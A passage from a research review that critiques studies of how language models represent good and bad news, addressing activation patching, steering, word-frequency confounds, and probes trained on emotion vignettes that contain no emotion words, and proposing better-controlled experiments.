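Both messages also contain easier clues. The bad contract news includes "let go", and the biopsy message says that the speaker needs further treatment. A model could ignore "not renewed" and "positive" and still respond correctly. A stricter version would leave out the rest of each message and compare "My contract was renewed" with "My contract was not renewed", or a positive biopsy with a negative one. Even then, the model might have learned "positive biopsy" as a phrase, but it could not succeed on the biopsies with just a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, because that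 would class the positive result as good news and the negative one as bad.

The contract baseline, "My contract renewal came through this week," is good news, so it is a poor zero point. It makes the gap for the pay increase smaller and the gap for the lost job larger.

In another case, the topic may not have stayed fixed. A figure caption in the paper seems to pair the bad news "I gained back all the weight I had lost over six months" with a baseline about completing a long hiking trail. The bad news is a good test of word polarity, since "gained" often describes something good and "lost" something bad. But if the caption is right, the difference from the baseline could partly come from the change of topic from hiking to weight.

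The models may also have got some of these messages wrong. They moved in the wrong direction on 5 to 14% of the bad news, and Venkatesh reports scores for each condition rather than each message.

Models often get negation wrong. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Adding "not" shifted the models' preference in the right direction in 95 to 98% of cases, but they preferred the right answer to the wrong one in only 45 to 58%. Attention in the later layers caused some of these errors by promoting words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of the "not". Blocking this attention raised accuracy on the negated prompts to between 64 and 69%.

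A score gap resembles the first of these measurements. A model could pass Venkatesh's test on "not renewed" because "not" made warm words somewhat less likely, even though "renewed" still made them too likely.

### Bad news early, good news late

The paper is best known for its claim about depth. Venkatesh patched the residual stream from each good or bad message into the run on its neutral baseline, one layer at a time, and recorded the layer with the largest effect on the score.

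Good news had its largest effect 53 to 66% of the way through the models, and bad news 14 to 27%. Venkatesh compared the two sets of peak layers with a Mann-Whitney test, which measures whether values in one set tend to be higher than values in the other. The p-values were below one in a billion in all three models. The test statistics imply that the effect of a randomly chosen piece of good news peaks later than that of a randomly chosen piece of bad news about 78% of the time in Llama, 81% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 75% in Qwen2.5-3B, counting ties as half.

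He also tested the difference within each domain, in case it came from the vocabulary of one of them. In academia and personal life, the p-values were below .0001 in every model. In careers, they were .032 for Llama, .0017 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and .069 for Qwen2.5-3B. He writes in the main text that all nine p-values are below .05, but the career result for Qwen2.5-3B is not. In the appendix, he calls the career results for Llama and Qwen2.5-3B borderline. A strict correction for nine tests would require a p-value below .05/9 ≈ .0056, and among the career results only the one for Qwen2.5-1.5B would pass.

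Venkatesh suggests that career news is weaker because people write it in more formal and hedged language. Career news may also depend more on combinations of words, such as "not renewed". In the two models that Zhou and colleagues studied most closely, attention first moved information about "not" to the word it negates, before middle layers passed on a combined meaning. Bad news that depends on "not" should therefore take effect in later layers than bad news that depends on "rejected". Comparing peak layers for messages with and without negation would test this.

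The domain check shows that the difference in depth also appears outside academia. But it cannot show that models use the same signal in all three domains, because it analyses each separately. A model with one set of associations for admissions and another for biopsies could produce the same peaks in both.

### What a peak layer means

The depth result depends on two choices that the paper does not specify. One is whether the "maximum" patch effect is the largest signed value or the largest absolute value. This makes little difference for good news, which should raise the score when copied into the baseline, but it matters for bad news, which should lower it. Suppose that copying in a rejection changes the score by 0 in an early layer, −2 in a middle layer and −4 in a late one. The largest absolute value is in the late layer, where the rejection has the most effect, but the largest signed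 value is in the early layer, where it has none.

There is some evidence for each reading. For bad news, the rank correlation between the size of the peak effect and the score gap ranged from −.49 to −.68. Absolute values would explain this, since messages with stronger effects should have more negative gaps. But the paper's heatmaps, which show the effect at each layer and token for a few messages, use a signed scale where bright cells mean the score went up. The paper says the bad-news heatmaps show more activity in the lowest layers. If this refers to bright cells, copying in bad news there made the reply warmer.

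Venkatesh also doesn't specify which token positions he overwrote when he looked for the peak layer. If he overwrote every position at once, the model would continue exactly as if it had been given the good or bad message from the start. The effect would then equal the full score gap at every layer, and there would be no peak. He probably did not do this, because the peak effect would then have matched the gap almost perfectly, and for good news the rank correlation between them was only .11 to .37.

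If he overwrote only the final position, doing so in early layers would have little effect, because attention would not yet have moved the information there from earlier words. *Semantic Gravity Wells* reports this pattern in a 28-layer model instructed to avoid a certain word. Patching a single position had no effect in layers 0 to 17 and had its largest effects in later layers. At the end of a model, patching the final position has a large effect. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes patching the position where the model gives its answer in two artificial tasks. With one block of the model left to run, this restored 97.5% and 98.4% of the original difference in output. With none left, it necessarily restored all of it.

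Patching only the final position would therefore push the peak for good news towards later layers, however the model processes good news. If the maximum was also signed, taking it would push the peak for bad news towards early layers, where the effect is zero rather than negative. These two choices could produce much of the reported difference even in a model that processes good and bad news in the same way. They don't fully explain it, since good news should then peak later than 53 to 66% of the way through the layers.

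Venkatesh made the heatmaps by overwriting one position at a time. At the first layer, this swaps one word's vector for another's. Venkatesh lined up the messages from the end, so if each word is one token, "rejected" replaces "an" in the neutral email, and the input in effect becomes "I just received rejected email about my PhD program today." An effect at this layer is therefore unsurprising. Patching the same position at a later layer may have less effect, because attention has already copied information from it to other words. An early peak at "rejected" would then show where the news is stored at that layer, and the model could still compute what it means for the speaker many layers later.

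Information can also build up at tokens outside the message. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied choices between sooner and later rewards in Qwen3-4B. The model's preference became clearly separable only over the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. They chose a model with a fixed prompt format partly so that tokens would line up between the two runs. The tokens in Venkatesh's messages often do not line up in this way.

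The choice of anchors also affects the result. Of the six words on the negative side of the score, only "sorry" is a natural response to bad news. The others are flat or neutral, so the score mostly separates warm replies from flat ones. If a rejection made "sorry" about 400 times as likely (an increase of 6 in log probability), the average log probability of the six words would rise by only 1. The score would change just as much if the average for the warm words fell by 1.

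Venkatesh tried two other sets of anchors, one with words like "unfortunately" and "sadly" and the other with words like "failed" and "denied". The average gaps kept the right sign in every model, which is good evidence that bad news does more than make replies flat. The "unfortunately" set also gave a much larger gap for bad news, at −20.19 instead of −9.16 in Qwen2.5-3B. But he did not report layer-by-layer patching with these sets, so the evidence for the difference in depth still comes only from the original set. The blog post suggests that the metric may capture bad news better than good news.

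A score based on differences can also change simply because a patch has damaged the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any patch that disrupts a model can make its predictions more uniform, which can look like a shift from one answer to the other. A model probably already leans towards warm words after "My contract renewal came through", so disrupting it would lower the score, as bad news should. Overwriting "an" with "rejected" seems quite likely to disrupt it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the probabilities of the individual answers, which here would show whether "sorry" had become more likely or "congratulations" had only become less likely.

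### Steering from neutral to good

Venkatesh also tested whether he could make the models reply more warmly to neutral messages. Using 50 randomly chosen pairs of good and neutral messages, he computed the mean difference in their final-token activations at the median peak layer for good news. He then scaled this difference to length 1 and added it at different strengths while the models read 50 neutral messages, such as one about borrowing a library book.

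Adding the direction at a strength of 10 raised the score for every message in Llama and Qwen2.5-1.5B and for 92% of messages in Qwen2.5-3B. The average increases were 4.43, 3.07 and 1.13, respectively. Subtracting the direction at the same strength lowered the score for 70%, 82% and 84% of messages, in the same order.

Because the direction runs from neutral to good, it mixes valence with salience, and subtracting it reduces both. If a reply then starts with "noted" instead of "congratulations", the model might now be treating the library visit as bad, or only as less important. The score can hardly distinguish the two, because the words on its negative side are mostly flat. Venkatesh could have avoided this problem by computing good minus bad from the messages he already had.

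The increase in Llama was also larger than the average gap that real good news produced (4.43 against 2.66). In Qwen2.5-3B, the increase was less than a fifth of the gap (1.13 against 6.27). The same strength therefore had a much larger effect in Llama, relative to real good news, than in Qwen. Venkatesh does not report a comparison with random directions, so it is unclear how much of the fall in the score after subtraction came from disrupting the model. The score is also based on words like "congratulations", so the direction may only promote those words.

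Steering with bad news worked less well. Venkatesh built a second direction from bad messages minus neutral ones, at the layer where the signal for bad news peaked. Its effect was weak and fairly flat in both Qwen models. In Llama the response was "strongly inverted", which could mean that the score fell as the direction was added, as it should, or that it rose. The paper recommends monitoring the early signal for bad news, partly because it is "predictably steerable". The results don't support that claim, at least in the Qwen models. We might expect such results if bad news had its main effect outside the early layers.

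### One axis or two processes

Venkatesh concludes that good and bad are "not two ends of a single valence axis" but separate processes that happen at different depths. A difference in depth, even if real, doesn't show that the processes are separate. Camporese, in *Emotion Geometry in LLMs*, steered the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B along a single direction, computed from positive messages minus negative ones. Adding the direction made the generated text more positive mainly at layers 12 to 16, and had the opposite effect from about layer 24 on. Subtracting it made the text more negative across a wider range, layers 8 to 20.

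Pushing in opposite directions along a single axis can therefore have different effects at different depths, because the layers that use the axis may respond unevenly. The pattern is roughly the reverse of Venkatesh's, in which bad news was concentrated in a few layers and good news was spread out. Camporese used only four prompts for this comparison and calls it a pilot, so it is weak evidence about which pattern is typical, though better evidence that the pattern a study finds depends on its method.

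Hollowell looked for a similar difference in his Gemma 2 models. He checked how highly each emotion's vector at each layer ranked the emotion's own word among the 256,000 tokens the model can produce. In the four smaller models, positive words ranked higher at the first layer, with median ranks of about 1,000 to 1,900, compared with 6,700 to 11,300 for negative words. This held after he controlled for word frequency. By the last layer, negative words ranked slightly higher in all six models.

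So positive words came first in these models and negative words finished ahead, the opposite of the order in the title *Negative Before Positive*. But the two studies measure different things. An emotion's name can be easy to read from a vector at a layer that doesn't influence how the model responds to news. Hollowell says only patching could settle which way the causal difference goes in Gemma.

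### Negativity bias or distinctive words

Venkatesh offers two explanations for the difference in depth. One is a loose parallel with the negativity bias in people and animals, which respond faster to threats than to rewards. The other, which he calls simpler, is that words like "rejected", "failed" and "denied" are more distinctive than words for good outcomes, so a model can identify bad news from less context.

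The parallel with people is not very convincing. An animal that notices a threat sooner has more time to escape, but a transformer runs all its layers before it produces a word, so it gains no time by detecting bad news in an early layer. The human bias isn't always early, either. *The neural basis of the negativity bias* (Sharpe, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a stronger brain response to negative stimuli, starting about half a second after they appear, during a late stage of evaluation.

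The explanation from distinctive words fits better with the valence already present in embedding tables, and with how easily "rejected" gives away the outcome. It also supports the view that models rely on word associations, at least for bad news. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need messages in which the words and the outcome point in different directions, for example:

| | "accepted" | "rejected" |
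|---|---|---|
| "The department … my application." | Good for the speaker | Bad for the speaker |
| "The judge … the case against me." | Bad for the speaker | Good for the speaker |

Each word and each setting appears once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. A model that only adds a score for the word to a score for the setting can't get all four cases right, because it would have to score "accepted" above "rejected" for the department and below it for the judge.

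The two messages in each row also differ by a single word, so a researcher could patch one directly into the other without a neutral baseline or misaligned tokens. *Refit the Probe* divides the change in score produced by the patch by the full difference in score between the two messages, which would avoid the confusion over signs. A change of −3 out of a full difference of −4 gives .75, as does +3 out of +4. The negative anchors should be words that people actually use to respond to bad news.

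If bad news takes effect early because the word "rejected" is distinctive, the early peak should also appear when the judge rejects the case, which is good for the speaker. If models process bad outcomes early whatever the wording, the early peak should appear both when the department rejects the application and when the judge accepts the case. If good and bad news peak at the same depth once the measurement is fixed, neither explanation is needed.

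## Word frequency and the case of "accepted"

"Accepted" and "rejected" probably don't occur equally often in a model's training text, so a study that compares good news with bad news may partly be comparing common words with rare ones.

Suppose a model stores a word's valence as one number and the base-10 logarithm of its frequency as another. The good words in a test set average (1, 5) and the bad words average (−1, 4), so the good words are about ten times as common. Subtracting the bad average from the good average gives (2, 1), and dividing by its length, √5, gives a "valence direction" of about (0.89, 0.45). The average good word projects to 3.13 and the average bad word to 0.89, so the direction separates the two averages. But a very common neutral word, at (0, 7), also projects to 3.13, so a researcher who looked only at the projection would classify it as good.

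### Are pleasant words more common?

The Pollyanna hypothesis, which dates from 1969, holds that people favour pleasant words. Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer tested it in *Positive words carry less information than negative words* (2011), using lists of words that people had rated for valence: 1,034 in English, 2,902 in German and 1,034 in Spanish. They looked up how often each word appeared in about a trillion words of web text. Valence correlated with log frequency at .37 in English, .33 in German and .40 in Spanish.

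These correlations have many exceptions. "Party" and "sunrise" have the same valence rating, but "party" appears 144.7 times per million words and "sunrise" 6.8 times. Garcia and colleagues also found no detectable correlation in English between a word's frequency and its emotional strength, or salience, ignoring whether the word was pleasant or unpleasant. Researchers studying English words could therefore easily mistake frequency for valence, but are unlikely to mistake it for salience.

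Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, found instead that how positive a word is hardly depends on how common it is. They paid native speakers of ten languages to rate about 10,000 of the most common words in each. In all 24 collections of text, from books to song lyrics, more than half of the words scored above neutral. Ratings typically fell by only about 0.1 on a nine-point scale for every 10,000 places down the frequency ranking. An earlier study of English, *Positivity of the English language* (2011), also found only a "very limited, corpus-specific tendency" for common words to be more positive.

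On this account, pleasant words outnumber unpleasant ones, but a typical pleasant word isn't much more common than a typical unpleasant one. The two groups disagree mainly about whose word list to trust. Dodds and colleagues say that lists chosen by experts don't match the distribution of word frequencies in natural language. Garcia and colleagues say that an earlier online survey of word happiness didn't screen out careless raters, and that people tend to give agreeable answers.

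A language model researcher who picks clearly good and clearly bad outcomes by hand is working more like the psychologists who compiled the expert lists, so a frequency difference like the one Garcia and colleagues found is a real possibility. The difference could also be absent or run the other way, so the researcher has to count how often the words on their own list occur.

### How frequency affects a model

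A model's embedding table starts as random numbers, and training changes a word's vector only when the word appears. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, tracked this process in 339 copies of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, saved at different stages of training. The vectors of common words settled into their final arrangement sooner, while those of rarer words kept some trace of their random starting values.

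Whatever remains of a word's random initial values adds noise to its position along any valence direction. This noise can't create a valence signal, but it can distort a comparison between good and bad words. If the bad words in a test are rarer, the model will seem to represent good news more clearly, even if it treats good and bad the same way.

How often two words appear together may matter more than how often each appears. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. In some relations, a single linear formula can turn the model's representation of the country into its representation of the capital. Such a formula worked consistently once the two names had appeared together often enough in the training text, on average about 1,000 times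 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. The formula's quality correlated at .82 with how often the names appeared together, but only at .66 and .59 with how often each appeared. If valence works the same way, the useful count for "accepted" is how often it appears near words like "congratulations". This is a guess, because Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations for later work.

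Some of the main directions in a model's activations can also reflect word frequency, as in the example at the start of this section. Papadimitriou and Prince found that words of similar frequency rank moved closer together in the embedding table throughout training, long after the information about meaning in the table had stabilised. Researchers had already found dominant directions in older word vectors that were related to frequency and obscured meaning. When Wolfe and Caliskan removed the dominant directions from GPT-2's top layer, the correlation between their valence scores and human ratings rose from .32 to .76. However, their follow-up experiments suggest that these directions in GPT-2 mostly encode sentence structure, so a direction that obscures valence need not be related to frequency.

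A vector's projection onto a direction is its length times the cosine of its angle with that direction, so length matters too. Earlier research, which *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) builds on, found that common words have shorter embedding vectors than rare ones. If "rejected" had a vector twice as long as that of a more common bad word at the same angle, it would project twice as far towards bad. Comparing cosines instead of projections avoids this problem.

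### Common words as default answers

Models also tend to predict common words regardless of context, especially in their early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) translated the activations at each layer into a guess about the next word. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, such as "the". At the last layer, the share was about a third.

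One of their results shows how such a default could be mistaken for an effect of valence. They gave the model film reviews to label as positive or negative, with four worked examples. On average, the model favoured "positive" at every layer until the last. This early "positive" may be only a default answer, because the same model favoured option A in the middle layers of a multiple-choice test, where the letters have no valence. A researcher who looked only at the layer-by-layer results for the reviews might instead conclude that favourable judgments form early and unfavourable ones late.

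Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, traced part of this habit to a few entries in the last layer's activations that have extreme values for most inputs. Pythia-12b has 36 such entries out of 5,120. Setting those 36 to zero lowered the model's accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Setting 36 randomly chosen entries to zero changed almost nothing. The effect varies between models. In the 9B Gemma model, accuracy fell only from 48.4% to 48.0%.

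A constant preference for common words shouldn't affect the score gap in Venkatesh's experiment. If a model always adds 2 to the log probability of "happy", it adds 2 after both the acceptance and the neutral email, and the subtraction cancels it. The preference would matter if it changed between runs. For example, a patch that disrupts the activations could make the model favor common words more strongly, and some of the ten warm words in the score are probably more common than others.

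### The usual meaning of "accepted"

Most uses of "accepted" don't report good news for anyone. Accountants follow generally accepted principles, journals post accepted manuscripts, and shops list the cards accepted. "Rejected" also has neutral uses, such as when a scientist reports having rejected a hypothesis. A count of either word includes these neutral uses.

Dodds and colleagues ran into the same problem when they measured the mood of novels by averaging word ratings. In *Moby Dick* they had to leave out "cried", which usually means "shouted" there, and "Coffin", which is a surname.

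The problem matters more for a model that adjusts its representation of a word to the sentence. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) attributes 19 to 38% of the variation in the activations at a word to the word itself and 56 to 72% to the particular context. A model can therefore represent "accepted" quite differently in a letter of admission and in an accounting manual, though both representations start from the same vector.

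Suppose, using invented figures, that "accepted" appears 500,000 times in a training corpus and describes someone's good news in 10% of those uses, while "rejected" appears 200,000 times and describes someone's bad news in 40%. "Accepted" is the more common word, but its emotional meaning is rarer, with 50,000 uses against 80,000. A researcher who controlled for total counts would therefore correct in the wrong direction.

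These figures would also explain Venkatesh's depth result even if the model handles good and bad in the same way. The embedding vector for "rejected" would be fairly negative, because so many of its uses are, and later layers could use it almost at once. The vector for "accepted" would be close to neutral, so the model would need several layers to work out from context that the word referred to admission to a PhD program. Bad news would therefore take effect in earlier layers than good news. Nobody has counted the meanings, so this is only a possibility, but it is a more specific version of Venkatesh's own suggestion that bad-outcome words are more distinctive.

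### Why three domains are not enough

Venkatesh presented his check across three domains partly as a control for word frequency. He reasoned that if the difference in depth came from how often words like "accepted" and "rejected" occur in training data, it should disappear outside academia, where the vocabulary is "entirely different".

This reasoning fails if good-outcome words are more common than bad-outcome words in all three domains, not just in academic vocabulary, because every comparison would then have the same confound. A tendency like the one Garcia and colleagues found would make good-outcome words more common in all three. Venkatesh didn't measure word frequencies, so we can't tell from his results whether this happened.

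A domain check could control for word frequency if it included some domains where the good-news word is more common than the bad-news word and others where it is rarer. The good-news word is probably rarer in the biopsy messages, where "benign" is good news and "positive" is bad. If good news still peaked later in those messages, word frequency would be a poor explanation. But Venkatesh reports results by domain, and the personal domain mixes the biopsy with many other events.

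### Controls on emotion words

Hollowell did control for frequency when he found that, at the first layer of his 2B and 9B models, the names of positive emotions were easier to read from their vectors than those of negative ones. That comparison used 137 single-token emotion words with human valence ratings, 50 positive and 87 negative.

He checked whether word frequency could explain this lead. The positive and negative words did not differ detectably in frequency. When he adjusted for frequency statistically, the positive words stayed ahead in all four 2B and 9B models. They also stayed ahead when he compared only subsets of positive and negative words with matching frequencies.

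The first check would be weak on its own. With groups of 50 and 87, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(1/50 + 1/87) ≈ 0.18 standard deviations, so a true difference of a third of a standard deviation would often go undetected. The adjustment and the matching are more convincing because they don't depend on the groups being equal. Google hasn't released Gemma's training text, so any word counts are estimates from other text. Word counts also combine a word's different meanings. Hollowell's full list of 171 emotions includes "patient" and "resigned", but many uses of those words refer to people in hospital and politicians leaving office.

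Positive words did not keep their lead in the 27B models. In the controlled comparison, negative words were ahead at the first layer, with p = .026 in the tuned model and .079 in the base model. This reversal is hard to interpret because the typical emotion word in those models started at about rank 128,000 out of 256,000, which is the rank expected by chance. Hollowell also ran twelve such comparisons, at the first and last layers of six models, so a single p-value of .026 is not surprising.

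Around the middle layers of the 27B models, positive words became readable one or two layers before negative ones, but he did not control that comparison for frequency. At the last layer, the controlled comparison favoured negative words in all six models, significantly in three. So frequency doesn't seem to explain the early lead of positive words in the smaller models, but that lead doesn't hold across the Gemma 2 family.

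None of this confirms or refutes an early advantage for bad news, because a word can be readable at a layer that has no effect on the reply. A rejection could also influence the reply from an early layer through activations that this readout can't detect. The embedding tables of the 27B models already contain valence, but the typical emotion word isn't readable until layer 23 of 46.

### Counting words and meanings

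A proper test would start with a model whose training text is public. Llama and Qwen, which Venkatesh used, are unsuitable because their developers haven't released the training text. Macocco and colleagues had the same problem with most of their models, so they estimated word frequencies from Wikipedia articles. Because such estimates contain errors, controlling for frequency with them removes only part of its effect.

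OLMo and GPT-J are better choices because the words they were trained on can be counted. Merullo and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A search tool called What's In My Big Data? covers both models' training text and counts how often words occur, alone or together, in whole documents. The researchers' own program, Batch Search, counts words in the exact sequences that OLMo processed, so it can also give counts for any point during training. It searched about two trillion tokens for 10,000 terms in about a day, using 900 processors. The two methods gave very similar counts for the finished model.

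Counting meanings takes more work than counting words. A researcher could draw a random sample of sentences with "accepted" and label how many describe good news for somebody. If 10% of 200 sentences do, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the true share could be from 6% to 14%. With 2,000 sentences, the margin is 1.3 points, which is precise enough for matching words by this share.

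The researcher would then pair good and bad outcome words from the same domain with similar counts for the emotional meaning, and include some pairs where the good word is clearly rarer. The words in a pair should also have the same number of tokens, since models take longer to put together a word that is split into pieces. Finally, the researcher would fit a regression across all the messages:

score = b₀ + b₁ × valence + b₂ × log(frequency) + (an adjustment for each domain) + error

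Here b₁ is how much the score changes with valence when frequency and domain stay the same. If frequency explained the apparent effect of valence, b₁ would be near zero. To test the claim about depth, the researcher would replace the score with the layer where patching has its largest effect. The pairs with a rare good word are essential because, if every good word were more common than every bad one, the regression would have little basis for estimating b₁ and b₂ separately.

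A partial correlation is a simpler version of this calculation. It is the correlation that remains between two quantities after removing what each shares with a third. Write s for the score, v for valence and f for log frequency. Then

r(s, v without f) = [r(s,v) − r(s,f) × r(v,f)] / √[(1 − r(s,f)²)(1 − r(v,f)²)]

Suppose the score correlates with valence at .70 and with log frequency at .40, and valence correlates with log frequency at .30. The correlation between score and valence, controlling for log frequency, is then (.70 − .40 × .30) / √(.84 × .91) = .58 / .874 ≈ .66, so frequency would account for very little of the original .70.

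The formula also puts a rough limit on how much frequency can explain. The result is zero only if r(s,f) × r(v,f) equals r(s,v), and r(s,f) can't be more than 1. Garcia and colleagues found a correlation of .37 between valence and frequency for English words, so frequency could fully explain a correlation between a model's scores and valence of up to .37. Correlations of about .70 between a model's valence scores for single words and human ratings are therefore too high to come from frequency alone, provided that valence and frequency are related in a similar way in the word lists behind them. The limit can't be calculated for Venkatesh's peak layers, because nobody knows how strongly valence and frequency correlate among his messages.

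Crossing the two words with two settings makes "accepted" good news from a department and bad news from a judge. Each word then appears equally often with good and bad outcomes, so the design also removes the effect of single-word frequency. It does not remove the effect of phrase frequency, since "accepted my application" is probably much more common than "accepted the case against me".

### Invented words

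A stronger control uses words that never occurred in training. The researcher could explain in the prompt that in some town, an applicant whose form comes back "blicked" starts the course in September, while one whose form comes back "dovved" has to find something else to do. The test message is "My form came back blicked today." The researcher swaps the two definitions in half the runs, so the same message is good news in one half and bad news in the other.

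Neither word has a frequency or usual meaning that could favour one outcome. Both words appear equally often in the explanation, and any quirk in how a model splits "blicked" into tokens affects the good and bad versions equally. If the reply still changes with the definition, the model must be working out the outcome from the explanation.

The design would also test the claim about depth. Before the first layer, the vectors for "blicked" are identical in the good and bad runs, so copying them from one run to the other can't change anything. They differ only after attention brings in the definition. If bad news takes effect early because of the embedding vectors of words like "rejected", that early effect should disappear with "blicked", and good and bad news should peak at similar depths. If bad news still took effect first, neither frequency nor distinctive vocabulary could explain it.

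Berg and Kaiser gave their zones meaningless names for a similar reason, but they supplied the valence by steering the model. With invented words, the model would have to derive the valence from text.

A failure would be harder to interpret than a success. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models are worse at copying rare tokens from earlier in a text, even though the task is the same for any token. So a model might have a general signal for good and bad but fail because it can't connect a word as rare as "blicked" with its definition. The researcher should therefore first ask the model whether the applicant starts in September, and keep only the cases where it answers correctly.

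## Emotional meaning without emotional words

Besides using invented words, which a model has learned nothing about, researchers can leave out emotional words and describe only the situation. If a signal inside the model still responds to a bereavement when the text never names grief or sadness, the response can't depend on those words. Researchers can also keep the emotional words the same and change what happened, for example by changing a number. If the signal changes too, it must depend on more than the emotional words.

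### Ninety-six scenes

In March 2026, Keeman, a clinical psychologist, published a detailed test of the first kind. He wrote 96 short scenes with no emotion words, no stock phrases of praise or complaint, and no descriptions of what anyone was feeling. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, one plate is untouched, and a photo and a small urn stand where the other person used to sit.

The vignettes covered eight strong emotions: ecstasy, admiration, terror, amazement, grief, loathing, rage and vigilance. Each emotion had three topics, with four vignettes per topic. The grief vignettes, for example, were about a bereavement, the end of a career or the end of a relationship. Keeman also wrote 96 neutral texts on the same topics.

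He gave the texts to Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each in a base and a tuned version. The prompt gave two worked examples and then asked for the emotion, and he recorded the activation at the colon where the answer would begin. He then trained probes to separate the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts.

Keeman measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen emotional text higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. Suppose two emotional texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two neutral ones score 0.7 and 0.1. The emotional text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

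The probes scored 1.000 in all six models (one of Keeman's tables gives 0.999 for the tuned Gemma). The worked examples contained emotion words, but they don't explain this result, because the tuned Llama-3.2-1B also scored 1.000 without the examples. The base models did as well as the tuned ones, so learning to predict text was enough to produce whatever the probes detected.

### Vivid or emotional?

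The emotional vignettes were full of sensory detail and the neutral texts were flatter, so a probe might have learned to detect vivid writing rather than emotion. Keeman therefore wrote 24 vivid texts with no emotional content, about subjects such as watchmaking, cave formations and canal locks. They averaged 104.5 words, compared with 115.8 for the emotional vignettes. He ran them through the tuned Llama-3.2-1B and applied the probe without retraining it. On average, the probe gave the new texts a 4% probability of being emotional, compared with 99.9% for the emotional vignettes. The highest probability for any of the new texts was 34%, for a description of a salt flat.

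This makes vivid description an unlikely explanation. But the 24 texts also leave out conflict, urgency and danger, so a probe that detected drama would pass too. This is a small objection, because drama is close to what salience means.

The probes' early success is a more serious reason for caution. The AUROC reached its ceiling at layer 3 of 32 in the tuned Llama-3-8B, and between 9% and 38% of the way through the layers across the six models. Early layers mostly represent individual words and short phrases. In the tuned Llama-3.2-1B, the ceiling came at layer 4, but the probe needed later layers to reject the vivid neutral texts. The average probability it gave them of being emotional fell from 32% at the earliest layer to below 17% by layer 7 and 4% at layer 10. Keeman attributes the early confusion to vocabulary that the vivid and emotional texts share. A perfect score in an early layer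 may therefore depend partly on ordinary words.

### Naming the emotion

Keeman also trained probes to identify which of the eight emotions a text conveyed. For comparison, he used 80 texts from a crowdsourced collection in which people named their emotions. The table gives the AUROC for each set, and for probes that he trained on one set and tested on the other. (He gives chance as 12.5%, which is right for accuracy, but under the usual ways of extending AUROC to eight classes it is still 0.5.)

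| Model | With emotion words | Without emotion words | Trained with, tested without | Trained without, tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B tuned | .999 | .933 | .809 | .924 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 1.000 | .954 | .852 | .961 |
| Llama-3-8B tuned | 1.000 | .981 | .925 | .950 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 1.000 | .988 | .927 | .947 |
| Gemma-2-9B tuned | 1.000 | .987 | .921 | .956 |
| Gemma-2-9B base | 1.000 | .989 | .943 | .958 |

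Probe scores were 1 to 7 points lower without emotion words, and the largest drops were in the smallest model. So emotion words help a probe identify the emotion, but it can still do this quite well without them.

Probes trained without emotion words also transferred better than probes trained with them. Keeman takes this to mean that the vignettes produce a purer emotion signal, whereas probes trained on the other set rely partly on words that the vignettes lack. But the texts with emotion words are also easier to classify, so any probe should do better on them. It is fairer to compare each transfer score with the score of a probe trained and tested on the target set. In the tuned Llama-3.2-1B, transfer to the vignettes is .124 below that baseline (.933 − .809), and transfer the other way is .075 below it (.999 − .924). These gaps differ by 5 to 6 points in the smallest models and by about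 2 points or less in the four larger ones, so most of the imbalance in the larger models disappears.

Switching off attention in one layer at a time gave another sign that emotion words are a shortcut. In the tuned Llama-3.2-1B, this lowered accuracy by more than 20% for 12 of the 16 layers when the text had no emotion words, but for only one layer when it had them. Without a word like "furious", the small model apparently needed most of its layers to work out the emotion from the scene. In Gemma-2-9B, switching off any single layer's attention had a smaller effect than this on both sets.

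### What the patches carried

Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use, so Keeman also tried activation patching. He copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on vignettes without them. When both texts conveyed the same emotion, the patch succeeded in up to 7 of 8 pairs at the best layer. When they conveyed different emotions, such as rage copied into grief, it succeeded in all 17 pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are 53–98% and 82–100%.

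Keeman concludes that the patches carried salience, meaning they signaled that something emotional was happening, and that the model then correctly identified the vignette's own emotion. This would explain why rage patches helped as much as grief patches.

However, he counts a patch as successful if it moves the model's prediction towards the emotion of the source text. By that definition, copying rage into a grief vignette succeeded because the prediction moved towards rage, so the patch carried a particular emotion and not just salience. His conclusion requires that the model still named grief. His description doesn't make clear which happened, so the patching is weak evidence for a separate salience signal. Patches from neutral texts would help to settle this, because they should not improve the model's answers if the improvement comes from salience.

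### Emotional, but good or bad?

Keeman's main probe puts ecstasy and grief, which are both salient, in the same class. Its perfect score therefore can't show that the models separate good from bad when a text has no emotion words.

The probes that name emotions come closer to showing that models represent good and bad in general, since they must distinguish ecstasy from grief. But a probe could do this just as well with eight unrelated signals, one for each emotion, as with a single direction from bad to good. The probes might also have learned topics. If three bereavement vignettes are in the training set and the fourth is in the test set, a probe can label the fourth correctly by learning that bereavement goes with grief.

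Keeman tested whether vignettes about one emotion resembled one another across topics more than they resembled vignettes about other emotions. He ran the test for each emotion in each model, and none of the 48 results was significant after correction for multiple tests. He estimated that the test had only about a 20 to 40% chance of detecting differences as small as most of those he observed, so the results are weak evidence either way.

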